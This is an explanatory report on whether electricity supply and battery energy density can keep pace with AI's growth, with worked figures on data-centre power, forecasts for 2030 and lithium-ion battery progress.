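# Whether battery and energy technology can keep up with AI

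## Power, energy, energy density and what "keeping up" means

Most artificial intelligence (AI) computing happens in data centres, which draw power from the grid or from on-site generators. The rest happens in robots, drones, phones and other battery-powered machines. AI computing has recently grown by a factor of two to three a year, while batteries and power systems improve or expand by a few percent to a few tens of percent a year.

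Informed people interpret that gap differently. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts, reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) that bottlenecks in energy supply chains and chip manufacturing had tightened over the previous year. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) asked whether US electricity production would keep up with data centres and answered "Probably." They can both be right, because bottlenecks can delay new supply without preventing it.

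### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which a device uses or supplies energy, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in watt-hours. A 40-watt bulb that burns for five hours uses 200 watt-hours, an example from *Measuring electricity* by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a trillion watt-hours. For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

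Power capacity is the most power a plant can supply. A 1 MW generator produces 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) in an hour at full output and 0.5 MWh at half output, as EIA's *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* explains. A year has 8,760 hours, so a 1 GW plant running constantly at full output would produce 8.76 TWh. Real plants produce less. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output divided by that maximum. Capacity factors vary widely between technologies. The US figures for 2025 below come from EIA's *Capacity Factors for Utility Scale Generators Primarily Using Non-Fossil Fuels* and, for gas and coal, from North American Clean Energy's *Renewables Are 30% of U.S. Electrical Generation*.

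| Source | Capacity factor, 2025 | Yearly output of 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 91.1% | 8.0 TWh |
| Natural gas | 58.4% | 5.1 TWh |
| Coal | 48.7% | 4.3 TWh |
| Wind | 33.8% | 3.0 TWh |
| Solar panels | 24.0% | 2.1 TWh |

A gigawatt of new solar panels therefore yields about a quarter as much electricity in a year as a gigawatt of nuclear. The yearly average also doesn't show how much solar output varies. US solar farms ran at 31.9% of capacity in June 2025 and 13.1% in December, and they produced nothing at night. Gas plants have a middling capacity factor because operators often leave them idle until they need them. Since gas plants can run when needed, they provide firm power, meaning supply that a customer can rely on at any hour, which solar can't provide without storage.

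### What a data centre does with its power

AI companies use electricity for two kinds of work: training, which builds a model by computation on large amounts of data, and inference, which runs the finished model for users. Ostrovsky puts a recent large training run at around 10²⁶ calculations. Training the final version of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. A free chatbot's answer to a 100-word message takes only about 0.6 watt-hours, which would run the 40-watt bulb for 54 seconds, but about a billion people use ChatGPT alone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research, with training counted under research.

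The chips themselves get less than half of the electricity. Epoch AI worked out the overhead for a modern AI data centre at peak operation in three steps, starting from one watt delivered to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the calculation:

- The rest of the server, including its ordinary processors and internal connections, raises the total to 1.53 watts.
- Network switches and other computing equipment outside the servers multiply that by 1.14.
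- Cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion multiply it again by 1.4.

The product is 2.44, so about 41% of the site's power reaches the GPUs. This estimate is based mostly on Nvidia's reference designs, and actual sites vary.

The last multiplier is a version of power usage effectiveness (PUE), the industry's standard ratio of a building's total energy use to that of its computing equipment. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average PUE of 1.52 for the sites surveyed. Weighting sites by size lowers the average to 1.36, and operators of new large facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower. The ratio cannot fall below 1, which limits the savings from better cooling. Going from 1.36 to 1.0 would be a one-time cut of 26% in electricity use.

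Because of this overhead, a data centre has at least two correct power figures. IT power covers only the computing equipment, and facility power covers everything. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle campus of Amazon and the AI company Anthropic as the largest operating site, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Multiplying that by 1.2, Epoch's default for operators like Amazon, gives roughly 1,240 MW of facility power.

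Converting between gigawatts and yearly terawatt-hours is hard because data centres seldom draw all the power they have reserved. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that US data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030. Divided by 8,760 hours, that is an average draw of 74 GW. But operators use only about half of their grid-connection capacity, since they build in spare equipment and allow for maintenance, so the same projection implies 148 GW of connections. Comparing the 148 GW with a list of power plants would overstate the need by a factor of two. How heavily servers are used also depends on the type of work. In the report's model, training servers run at 80% of their computing capability in 2030 and inference servers at 20%.

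### Wires and batteries

A data centre stays in one place, so it can get its power through a wire, and the weight of the equipment supplying that power doesn't matter. A mobile machine has to carry its energy. *Leading the Pack* (Bergschneider, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a review of batteries for humanoid robots, notes that a cable gives a robot unrestricted power but limits its movement, while a battery lets it move freely but puts more load on its joints and motors.

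For machines that carry a battery, energy density matters most. It is measured per kilogram (Wh/kg) or per litre (Wh/L), and multiplying the first by the battery's density in kilograms per litre gives the second. Weight is the tighter limit for aircraft, drones and mobile robots, and volume is the tighter limit for phones and laptops, according to *Battery Energy Density in 2026* (2025).

Energy density also depends on whether the cell or the pack is measured. A cell is the basic battery unit; a pack is many cells plus casing, wiring, cooling and electronics. *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries* (Frith, Lacey and Ulissi, 2023) gives an example using lithium iron phosphate, a common and relatively cheap battery chemistry, in which cells with 160 Wh/kg and 330 Wh/L become a pack with about 135 Wh/kg and 210 Wh/L. The pack's energy density is 16% lower by weight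 and 36% lower by volume, even though this is an efficient design. Standard packs keep only 35–40% of the cell's energy per litre. Control software also holds some charge in reserve to protect the battery, which reduces the usable energy further.

Slow progress in watt-hours per kilogram is a problem for robots but matters little for data centres. Running New Carlisle's computing equipment for one hour from packs at 135 Wh/kg would take about 7,700 tonnes of battery. That weight would be impractical in a vehicle, but for batteries on a concrete pad the main constraint is cost. Data centres use batteries partly because the power drawn by AI workloads can swing by more than half of the servers' rated power within a second, and the IEA expects operators to have installed 20–25 GW of storage by 2030. For these stationary batteries, price, lifespan and fire safety usually matter more than weight.

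### Why growth rates mislead

The usual way to compare AI with energy is to compare growth rates, and doubling times make them easier to picture. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then after T years it has grown by g to the power T. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln g

A quantity that grows by a factor of 2.5 each year has a doubling time of T = 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. For a quantity that grows 5% a year, g is 1.05 and T = 0.693 / 0.0488 = 14.2 years. Over a decade, the first would grow more than 9,000-fold and the second by 63%.

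The 2.5 figure is Epoch AI's estimate of the new AI computing capacity that comes into use each quarter. Electricity use grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt. According to the IEA, electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, a rate that would double it in just under 21 months.

Even with the right growth rate, the comparison leaves out size. Suppose a user takes 2% of today's electricity supply and doubles its use every year, while total supply grows by 3% a year and nobody else uses more. The user's consumption rises by 2% of today's supply in the first year, 4% in the second and 8% in the third.

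| Year | User's consumption | Extra demand since start | Extra supply since start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 16 | 14 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 32 | 30 | 12.6 |

(All figures are percentages of today's total supply.)

A supply that grows by 3% a year can meet the needs of a user that grows by 100% a year for two years, then fall well short in the third. The shortage comes from the user's rising share of the total, since both growth rates stay the same throughout. The lack of a shortage through year two is therefore weak evidence about year three.

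Where data centres sit on this path depends on whether one looks at the world, a country or a region. They used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and the IEA's *Artificial intelligence* projects a share of about 3% by 2030. Spread evenly, the increase is about 0.3% of current world supply a year, which is small. For the United States, Smith and colleagues project a rise from 4.7% of national consumption in 2024 to 11.8% in 2030, or about 1.9% of 2024 consumption a year. That is a large increase for a country where generation has barely grown for decades. The load is also concentrated in particular regions, where the strain can be greater still.

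### Three meanings of "keeping up"

People who ask whether energy can keep up with AI may mean any of three things.

"Keeping up" may mean improving at the same rate as AI. Batteries and power plants have not done so and will not, but this has no consequences by itself. A data centre on the grid could keep growing even if battery energy density stood still for ten years. Even a robot just needs a battery pack that stores enough energy (watt-hours) and delivers enough power (watts) to finish its task, however fast AI grows.

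"Keeping up" may mean supplying the amount of power that AI developers want by the date they want it. This is the sense in which energy could slow AI, because chips can't run without power. The timing is a bigger risk than the amount. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* points out that a data centre can be running two to three years after its developer commits to it, while the wider energy system takes longer to plan and build.

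"Keeping up" may also mean supplying electricity at a price that buyers accept. A high enough price would also slow AI, since developers would buy less, but they tolerate high prices better than most buyers. Ostrovsky is optimistic mainly because energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. Households and factories on the same grid can't absorb high prices as easily, so a price that leaves AI unaffected could still hurt them.

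The second and third senses trade off against each other, because developers can often get power sooner by spending more. In the United States, developers who face slow grid connections are planning gas generators on their own sites. The IEA calculates that, to make that supply reliable, they must build 30–70% more generating equipment than their demand alone would require.

### What counts as a brake

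From here on, "brake" means a delay caused by a binding constraint. A constraint is binding when it alone sets the pace, so more of any other input would not help. For example, power is the binding constraint when chips sit in a warehouse because the site has no electricity, while chips are the binding constraint when a building has electricity but stands empty for lack of them.

In a hypothetical project, the building would be ready in 24 months, the chips in 12 and the grid connection in 36. Power delays this project by 12 months, the difference between its lead time and the next longest. Speeding up the connection by more than a year would save no additional time, because the building would still take 24 months. If chip delivery slipped to 36 months, power would no longer add any delay, even though the grid connection would take just as long as before. Ch
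ip deliveries could slip, since the IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last through at least the end of 2027. Long waits for electricity therefore do not show that energy is slowing AI unless we also know how long developers were waiting for everything else.

Higher costs limit AI's growth only when they cause someone to postpone a project or make it smaller. A developer who overbuilds gas generators and still opens on schedule has lost money without delaying the project.

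A brake is also different from a stop, after which waiting longer brings no more growth. NS Energy, summarising the IEA's 2025 findings, reported that strained grids put around 20% of planned data centre projects at risk of delay, which would be a brake. In the IEA's pessimistic "Headwinds" scenario, data centres' electricity use levels off at around 700 TWh a year. But slow adoption of AI accounts for much of that levelling off, and data centres' computing services keep growing even then because the equipment becomes more efficient.

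A delay at one site does not necessarily delay AI as a whole, because the developer may send the chips to another site with spare power. This is easiest for inference, which can run in many places at once. Training the largest models has tended to need a lot of power in one place, but Ostrovsky expects companies to spread training across several data centres linked by fibre-optic cable.

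## How fast AI's demand for electricity is growing

AI's power capacity has been roughly doubling every year, and AI computing has grown even faster. Forecasters roughly agree about the recent past but differ widely about 2030, mainly because they expect companies to buy different numbers of chips.

### From computing to power

The power AI needs is the computing it performs divided by the computing its hardware gets from each unit of energy:

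power = computing per second / computing per joule

A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second. Likewise, the yearly growth factor for power is the growth factor for computing divided by the growth factor for efficiency.

Installed AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The power needed to run all the chips therefore grew about 1.9-fold (2.6 ÷ 1.4), a doubling time of just over 13 months.

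The efficiency figure is the less certain of the two. Leading AI chips became 40% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI found an improvement of only 26% a year for a broader set of GPUs, and at that rate power would have grown 2.1-fold. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports gains of 30–40% a year for leading chips over the past decade, and says these gains are gradually slowing. Older chips still in service make the average installed chip less efficient than the newest one, but if computing and efficiency both grow steadily, the average improves at the same rate as the newest chips.

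The IEA also used satellite images to track 21 very large AI data centres in the United States, and found that their floor space and estimated capacity had tripled within 18 months, or grown about 2.1-fold a year.

OpenAI's power capacity has grown faster than that, roughly tripling each year. According to its disclosures, collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, it had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing grew around fourfold a year. Together, these rates imply that efficiency rose about 33% a year (4 / 3). This is consistent with the identity but can't be used as a test of it, because Epoch calculated the computing from the power.

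The amount of work AI chips can do has grown faster than their raw computing capacity. Epoch estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in the year that computing grew 2.6-fold. Electrical power grew 1.86-fold, so the chips could do about 2.5 times as much agent work per watt.

### How much capacity AI has

Running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would have taken about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW. Epoch AI calculated this figure from the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold. It multiplied the number of each type of chip by that chip's rated power, then multiplied the total by 2.5 for overhead.

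Rated power is the most a chip should draw, so 30 GW is closer to the maximum than to typical use. The count also includes chips that buyers had not yet switched on. Adding smaller manufacturers such as Cerebras, which it leaves out, would raise the total, but Epoch doubts the change would be large.

Epoch AI's survey of individual data centres offers a rough check. It draws on satellite images, permits and company statements, and now lists 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. The 86 sites listed in September 2026 held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the longer list has a similar share of AI's power, the world total is about 46 GW. Growing the 30 GW estimate by 1.86-fold a year gives a little over 50 GW by late November 2026. The two totals agree well for such different methods, although the 13 added sites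 probably raise the survey's share, which would lower the 46 GW somewhat.

In 2023, the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Allowing for a 40% annual improvement in efficiency, growth in the power needed for each quarter's new chips slowed from more than fourfold a year to about 1.8-fold. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips appears in its sales figures.

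### The largest sites and training runs

The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. In September 2026 the record holder was SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated its IT power at 946 MW. By early November the New Carlisle campus had overtaken it, but Epoch's latest ranking puts Colossus 2 first again, at 1,246 MW. Small leads are unreliable because about one in five of Epoch AI's estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

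Epoch AI reports that computing at the record site has doubled even faster, every seven months. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, compared with 2.3-fold for power, which implies that computing per unit of power has risen 43% a year, close to the 40% for chips. The computing and power figures aren't fully independent, because Epoch sometimes calculates a site's power from its chips.

Sites already under construction suggest that the record will grow more slowly than it has recently. The largest that Epoch tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Growth from 1,246 MW to that level implies a doubling time of about 20 months, whereas the recent trend would put the record above 4,000 MW by then. Epoch lists a planned site only once construction has started, so a fast builder could still start and finish a larger one by then.

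Training runs have their own forecast. In *Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper written with the power industry's research institute EPRI, Epoch AI concluded that the largest runs in 2030 will likely draw 4–16 GW each. The identity needs an extra term here, because a longer run spreads the same computing over more time:

power = total computing / (computing per joule × duration)

The computing used in the largest AI training runs has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. Their power demand has grown more slowly because chips have become 40% more energy-efficient each year and runs have become 26–50% longer, which spreads the computing over more time. The middle values imply that power demand has grown about 2.3-fold a year (4.5 / (1.4 × 1.38)). Epoch measured the growth directly at 2.2-fold a year, when the largest runs drew just over 100 MW.

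The forecast assumes that training runs will lengthen more slowly than they have so far. Many already last over 100 days, and a company that trains for a year risks finishing with an outdated model. If run length grows only 10–20% a year and computing keeps growing at its current pace, developers will need more chips running at once, so Epoch and EPRI expect power to grow by 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. Over five years, the difference between those two rates compounds to a factor of four, which accounts for the full range from 4 GW to 16 GW.

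Developers might instead respond to the limit on duration by slowing the growth of computing. The forecast also doesn't model whether anyone could supply that much power. Ostrovsky points out that the largest US power plant has a capacity of around 7 GW. A training run that needs more than that could still draw on several plants, since Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus.

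| Quantity (Epoch AI estimates) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Installed AI computing, year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | 9 months |
| Power to run it, at 40% efficiency growth | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| Computing at the largest site | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| IT power at the largest site | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Power for the largest training run | 2.2-fold | 11 months |

### How much electricity data centres use

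Unlike Epoch, the IEA estimates how much electricity data centres actually use, based on server shipments and servers' power needs. It estimates that all data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% from 2024. World electricity demand grew 3% in the same year, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. AI-focused sites used 155 TWh of the 485 TWh, according to IEA figures reported in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

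In the IEA's central projection, the Base Case, data centres use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, including 465 TWh at AI-focused sites. Electricity use at those sites would triple in five years, growing by an average of 25% a year. This implies a marked slowdown from the 50% growth the IEA measured in 2025.

Even the figures for past years are uncertain. S&P Global, a market-data company, puts data centres' electricity use in 2025 at 788 TWh, over 60% above the IEA's figure. Our World in Data attributes almost two-thirds of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which S&P includes and the IEA leaves out. The rest probably comes from a difference in method, because S&P starts from installed capacity and has to assume how heavily operators use it.

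Epoch's 30 GW seems at first to clash with the IEA's 155 TWh, since 30 GW running all year would use 263 TWh. Two adjustments close the gap:

- The 30 GW figure is for the end of 2025. If capacity doubled during the year, from 15 GW to 30 GW, it averaged about 22 GW, which would use 190 TWh.
- Because of idle time and maintenance, AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, by Epoch AI's estimate. That brings the total down to 114–152 TWh.

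The remaining difference is easily within the error of either estimate. The two organisations also count slightly different things, since some AI chips sit in ordinary data centres and AI-focused sites contain some ordinary servers.

The growth rates are harder to reconcile. Epoch's figures imply that capacity about doubled in 2025, while the IEA estimates that electricity use at AI-focused sites rose by half. Either the delay between a chip's sale and its first use is getting longer, one of the estimates is off, or the IEA's category includes a lot of slower-growing equipment. A constant delay wouldn't explain the gap, because it would lower electricity use without changing its growth rate.

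### Energy per task

The energy needed for a given task has fallen much faster than gains in chip efficiency alone would allow. The IEA estimates that it falls at least tenfold a year, and Google reported a 33-fold cut in energy per prompt over the 12 months to May 2025.

Better chips contribute a factor of 1.4 a year. Better models contribute a factor of about 2.8, because the computing needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. Together, these give a factor of about four. Operators can supply the rest by processing many requests in one batch, reusing stored results and calculating with less precise numbers.

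The tasks that have recently become popular take far more energy than a typical chatbot reply.

| Task | Energy | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Median text prompt to Google's Gemini, 2025 | 0.24 Wh | Google's own figure |
| Average ChatGPT query, 2025 | 0.34 Wh | OpenAI's own figure |
| 100-word message to a free chatbot, 2026 | 0.6 Wh | Includes a share of developing the model |
| Agentic request without reasoning | 1.1 Wh | GPUs only |
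| Text reply from a reasoning model | 7.6 Wh | GPUs only |
| Prompt 75,000 words long | 40 Wh | Epoch AI estimate from 2025 |
| Agentic request with reasoning | 50 Wh | GPUs only |

A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. In the IEA's comparison, the same medium-sized model used 0.05 Wh for a text reply with reasoning switched off and 7.6 Wh with it on, about 150 times as much. An agent multiplies this energy use by calling the model repeatedly.

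The GPU-only figures leave out the electricity used by the rest of the data center. To account for it, Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, doubles the 50 Wh to about 100 Wh. Epoch's estimate that GPUs get 41% of a site's power would make it about 120 Wh. An agentic request with reasoning therefore takes roughly 300 to 500 times as much energy as the typical Gemini or ChatGPT query. Someone who made 24 such requests a day, at 100 Wh each, would use 2.4 kWh, around 7% of the average American's electricity consumption.

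These figures for agents are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The IEA estimated them rather than measuring agents directly. It assumed four to six model calls per request and scaled up the energy use of one freely available model, which was not tuned for efficiency as a commercial service would be. Agents that work for hours make far more than six calls.

Total electricity use is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy per task. If the energy for a fixed task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused sites used 50% more electricity, AI must have done the equivalent of about 15 times as many of those tasks. Some of that growth came from more people using AI, as the IEA says major providers reported a threefold increase in active users over the past year. Some came from heavier tasks, and lower prices encouraged both, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Agents can also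 keep running when no one is waiting for a reply, which removes an old limit on use.

Greater efficiency also does little to reduce electricity use when demand exceeds supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. In that situation, a company that halves the energy per reply can serve twice as many replies from the same chips, and its electricity use barely changes. As long as the shortage lasts, the number of chips determines total electricity use.

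Ordinary chatbot questions account for little of the electricity AI uses. In a generous estimate, the IEA assumed 10 billion queries a day, about the number of internet searches worldwide, at 1 Wh each. That comes to 3.65 TWh a year, or around 2% of what AI-focused data centers used in 2025. The final training run for Grok 4 used 0.31 TWh, or 0.2% of the 2025 total.

Ritchie calls the remainder a puzzle. She thinks the most plausible explanation is AI built into other services, such as search summaries, advertising, content moderation and translation. Video generation, research experiments and business software must also account for some of it, but companies don't publish the breakdown. Agents could soon account for a large share. A billion requests a day at 100 Wh each would use 36.5 TWh a year, ten times the IEA's figure for text queries. The IEA's projection depends on growth like this.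 In *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) told an energy conference that the planned investment implies surging growth in new uses like agents.

### Forecasts for 2030

Forecasts must be in the same unit to be compared. The IEA's 465 TWh a year for AI-focused sites is an average draw of 53 GW. If sites draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, that corresponds to 66–88 GW of capacity.

| Forecast for 2030 | Region | AI power capacity | Basis |
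|---|---|---|---|
| IEA Base Case | World | 66–88 GW (converted) | Yearly chip shipments grow 2.2-fold from 2025 to 2030 |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | World | Over 100 GW | Chip production, investment and other forecasts |
| Ostrovsky | United States | Up to 100 GW | Recent trend continues |
| Simple extrapolation | World | About 660 GW | 30 GW grows 1.86-fold a year for five years |

The spread in the 2030 estimates comes mainly from different assumptions about chip shipments. The IEA has shipments growing 2.2-fold over five years, or 17% a year. On the trend since 2024, the power needed for each year's new chips would grow about 18-fold over the same period. The true gap is somewhat smaller because the IEA's figure counts chips, and newer chips draw more power. Efficiency matters much less. Assuming it improves by 26% a year instead of 40% changes the 2030 result by a factor of only 1.7.

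The 660 GW figure isn't credible as a forecast. It is roughly half of US generating capacity. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 per kilowatt or more, so the new sites would cost about $25 trillion. The IEA's own projection implies spending of $3.9 trillion on all data centres from 2026 to 2030.

But the IEA's projection is hard to reconcile with current growth. In it, companies add around 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030, or about 32 GW including networking and cooling. If Epoch's trend continues, they will add about 26 GW in 2026 and 48 GW in 2027, passing the IEA's 2030 rate three years early. For the IEA to be right, growth in chip sales has to slow sharply and soon. The IEA expects shortages of memory, equipment and capital to slow it, and they may, but the slowdown had not clearly begun by mid-2026. Demand therefore looks more likely to exceed the IEA's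 central figure than to fall below it.

The IEA's alternative cases don't cover this possibility well. By Ritchie's reading, its highest and lowest cases for 2030 are within around 100 TWh of the central one, because construction times and supply bottlenecks already largely determine how much data centre capacity can open by then. Yet Smith and colleagues project 649 TWh for US data centres alone, which would be over two-thirds of the IEA's world total, though the United States has only about half of the world's capacity today.

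Earlier forecasts have a short and mixed record. In April 2025 the IEA projected that all data centres would use 945 TWh in 2030 and that AI-focused use would more than quadruple, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. A year later its projection for the total was 950 TWh, and growth in 2025 had matched its expectations. However, this tests only the first year of a six-year forecast, which is the easiest to predict.

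The Epoch–EPRI forecast's starting estimate was too low. It put US AI capacity at 5 GW and assumed this was half of the world's, which implies 10 GW worldwide. In January 2026, Epoch estimated world capacity at 30 GW. If capacity keeps doubling every year from there, it will pass 100 GW before the end of 2027.

Forecasts for individual sites have been more accurate, at least a few months ahead. In mid-2026 Epoch projected the computing capacity of the five sites that now lead its ranking, for dates between June and November. Four of them have since reached the projected level or come within 1% of it. The fifth, Meta's Prometheus, was projected to have the equivalent of a million H100 chips by October and has about 770,000.

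## How fast battery energy density is improving

The energy a battery stores per kilogram has grown by up to 5% a year since the early 1990s, far more slowly than AI computing. Electric car packs have recently improved by more than 10% a year, but most of that gain probably came from removing dead weight and wasted space, which manufacturers can do only once.

### What sets energy density

A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium ions between two electrodes, the cathode and the anode, through a liquid called the electrolyte. Charging moves the ions to the anode. When the battery powers a device, the ions return to the cathode while electrons flow through the device's circuit.

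A battery's energy per kilogram depends on the voltage between the electrodes, the charge each gram of electrode can hold, and the weight of the parts that hold no charge. These parts include the casing, the electrolyte, the separator that keeps the electrodes from touching, and the metal foils, called current collectors, that carry electrons out of the cell.

Ignoring the inactive parts gives a theoretical maximum:

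specific energy (Wh/kg) = nFV / 3.6M

In nFV/M, n is the number of electrons that move in each unit of the reaction, F is the charge of a mole of electrons (96,485 coulombs), V is the voltage, and M is the weight in grams of a mole of the electrode materials. A coulomb times a volt is a joule, so the result is in joules per gram, and dividing by 3.6 converts it to watt-hours per kilogram. Leaving out V gives the charge per gram. *VQkit* (2026), a paper on software for materials calculations, gives this as 372 milliamp-hours per gram (mAh/g) for graphite, the usual anode material.

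Take a lithium iron phosphate cathode with a graphite anode, which runs at about 3.2 volts. One electron moves for each lithium ion, so n is 1. A mole of iron phosphate weighs 157.8 grams, and the six carbon atoms that host each lithium ion add 72.1 grams:

96,485 × 3.2 / (3.6 × 229.9) = 373 Wh/kg

The 160 Wh/kg cell in Frith and colleagues' example reaches 43% of this maximum, and its 135 Wh/kg pack reaches 36%.

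Nickel-based cathodes, which usually also contain manganese and cobalt, hold more charge than iron phosphate and run at about 3.7 volts, so their theoretical maximum with graphite is 584 Wh/kg. But they wear out quickly if more than about 75% of the lithium leaves the cathode, as Bergschneider and colleagues explain. Iron phosphate can release nearly all of its lithium. *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024), a study of battery costs, puts its practical limit at 160 mAh/g, compared with a theoretical limit of 170 mAh/g.

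| Wh/kg | Iron phosphate | Nickel-based |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, all lithium | 373 | 584 |
| Theory, usable lithium | 358 | 490 |
| Latest mass-produced cells | up to 205 | up to 265 |
| Typical packs | 125–180 | 160–220 |

The cell figures come from the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) and the pack figures from *Battery Energy Density in 2026*. Both cell types deliver a little over half of what their usable lithium would allow. This fits Frith and colleagues' estimate that inactive parts can make up 50% or more of a cell's weight.

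Manufacturers' own figures can be higher. The Chinese company CATL, the world's largest battery maker, claims 205 Wh/kg for an entire iron-phosphate pack. If that is right, its cells must store more energy per kilogram than the best the IEA lists.

### The record since 1991

*Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020) gives the most detailed history, using a database the two built of 1,716 cells from 1990 to 2019. They tracked the 98th percentile of energy density for each year instead of the maximum, so that a single unusual cell couldn't set the record. Their series therefore shows what manufacturers could achieve. Measuring what the average buyer got would have required data on each cell's market share.

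Other records cover different periods. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports a five-fold gain in battery energy per kilogram between 1990 and 2024. Frith and colleagues start their record with Sony's first commercial lithium-ion cell.

| Record | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in Progress | 1990 | Five times as much by 2024 | 4.8% |
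| Ziegler and Trancik, by weight | About 80 Wh/kg, 1991 | Over 250 Wh/kg, 2018 | 4.3% |
| Ziegler and Trancik, by volume | About 200 Wh/L, 1991 | Over 700 Wh/L, 2018 | 4.7% |
| Frith and colleagues, by weight | 120 Wh/kg, 1991 | 270 Wh/kg, 2023 | 2.6% |

So the usual figure of 5% a year is near the top of the range. Much of the disagreement is about the starting point, since the sources put the first lithium-ion cells at between 80 and 120 Wh/kg. The fivefold figure also starts a year before Sony's launch, so it may include the switch from an older type of battery.

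Progress in mass-produced cells may have slowed since 2018. The best cells exceeded 250 Wh/kg that year, and today's nickel-based car cells reach 265 Wh/kg according to the IEA, or 300 according to the highest estimate in *Battery Energy Density in 2026*. Even the higher figure implies growth of only about 2.3% a year. The comparison is rough because Ziegler and Trancik included cells for laptops and other electronics.

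### Why packs improved faster than cells

Packs have improved much faster recently. Between 2020 and 2024, their energy density rose by over 50% (11% a year) for nickel-based batteries and about 65% (13% a year) for iron phosphate, according to the IEA's *How can innovation help secure future battery markets and mineral supplies?* (2025).

Packs had already been improving quickly. The US Department of Energy's *Volumetric Energy Density of Lithium-ion Batteries Increased by More than Eight Times* (2022) covers 2008 to 2020, when the average vehicle pack's energy density rose from 55 to 450 Wh/L, according to InsideEVs. At Ziegler and Trancik's rate, the best cells would have improved only about 1.7-fold in those 12 years. The remaining, nearly fivefold improvement must have come from better packing and from carmakers switching to better cells that already existed.

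The main improvement in packing was removing the modules. A standard pack groups its cells into modules, each with its own frame and fasteners, while a "cell-to-pack" design puts the cells directly into the pack. According to Frith and colleagues, this raises the pack's energy per litre from 35–40% of the cells' to 64%. Switching designs would therefore increase a pack's energy per litre by 60–83% with the same cells. The low end of that range would explain nearly all of the gain for iron phosphate, and the high end would more than explain it.

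However, the IEA doesn't specify whether its figures are per litre or per kilogram, and better packing increases energy per kilogram less than energy per litre. Frith and colleagues' cell-to-pack design keeps 84% of the cells' energy per kilogram, while the ranges for nickel-based packs imply about 70%. If older iron-phosphate packs also kept 70%, better packing raised energy per kilogram by 20%, and the cells would have had to improve by 38% to account for the rest of the increase. The best iron-phosphate cells improved by about 28%, from 160 to 205 Wh/kg, over a slightly longer period.

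Little of that cell improvement came from chemistry either. The active materials are the same, with the same theoretical maximum of 373 Wh/kg, so the cells must have improved mostly by carrying less inactive weight. Thicker electrodes can reduce that weight because they need fewer layers of foil and separator.

Frith and colleagues put the energy density of nickel-based cells at 270 Wh/kg in early 2023, and the IEA put it at 265 Wh/kg in 2026. Since the cells barely changed, better packing probably accounts for most of the gain in nickel-based packs too, although a shift towards cells with more nickel may have raised the average.

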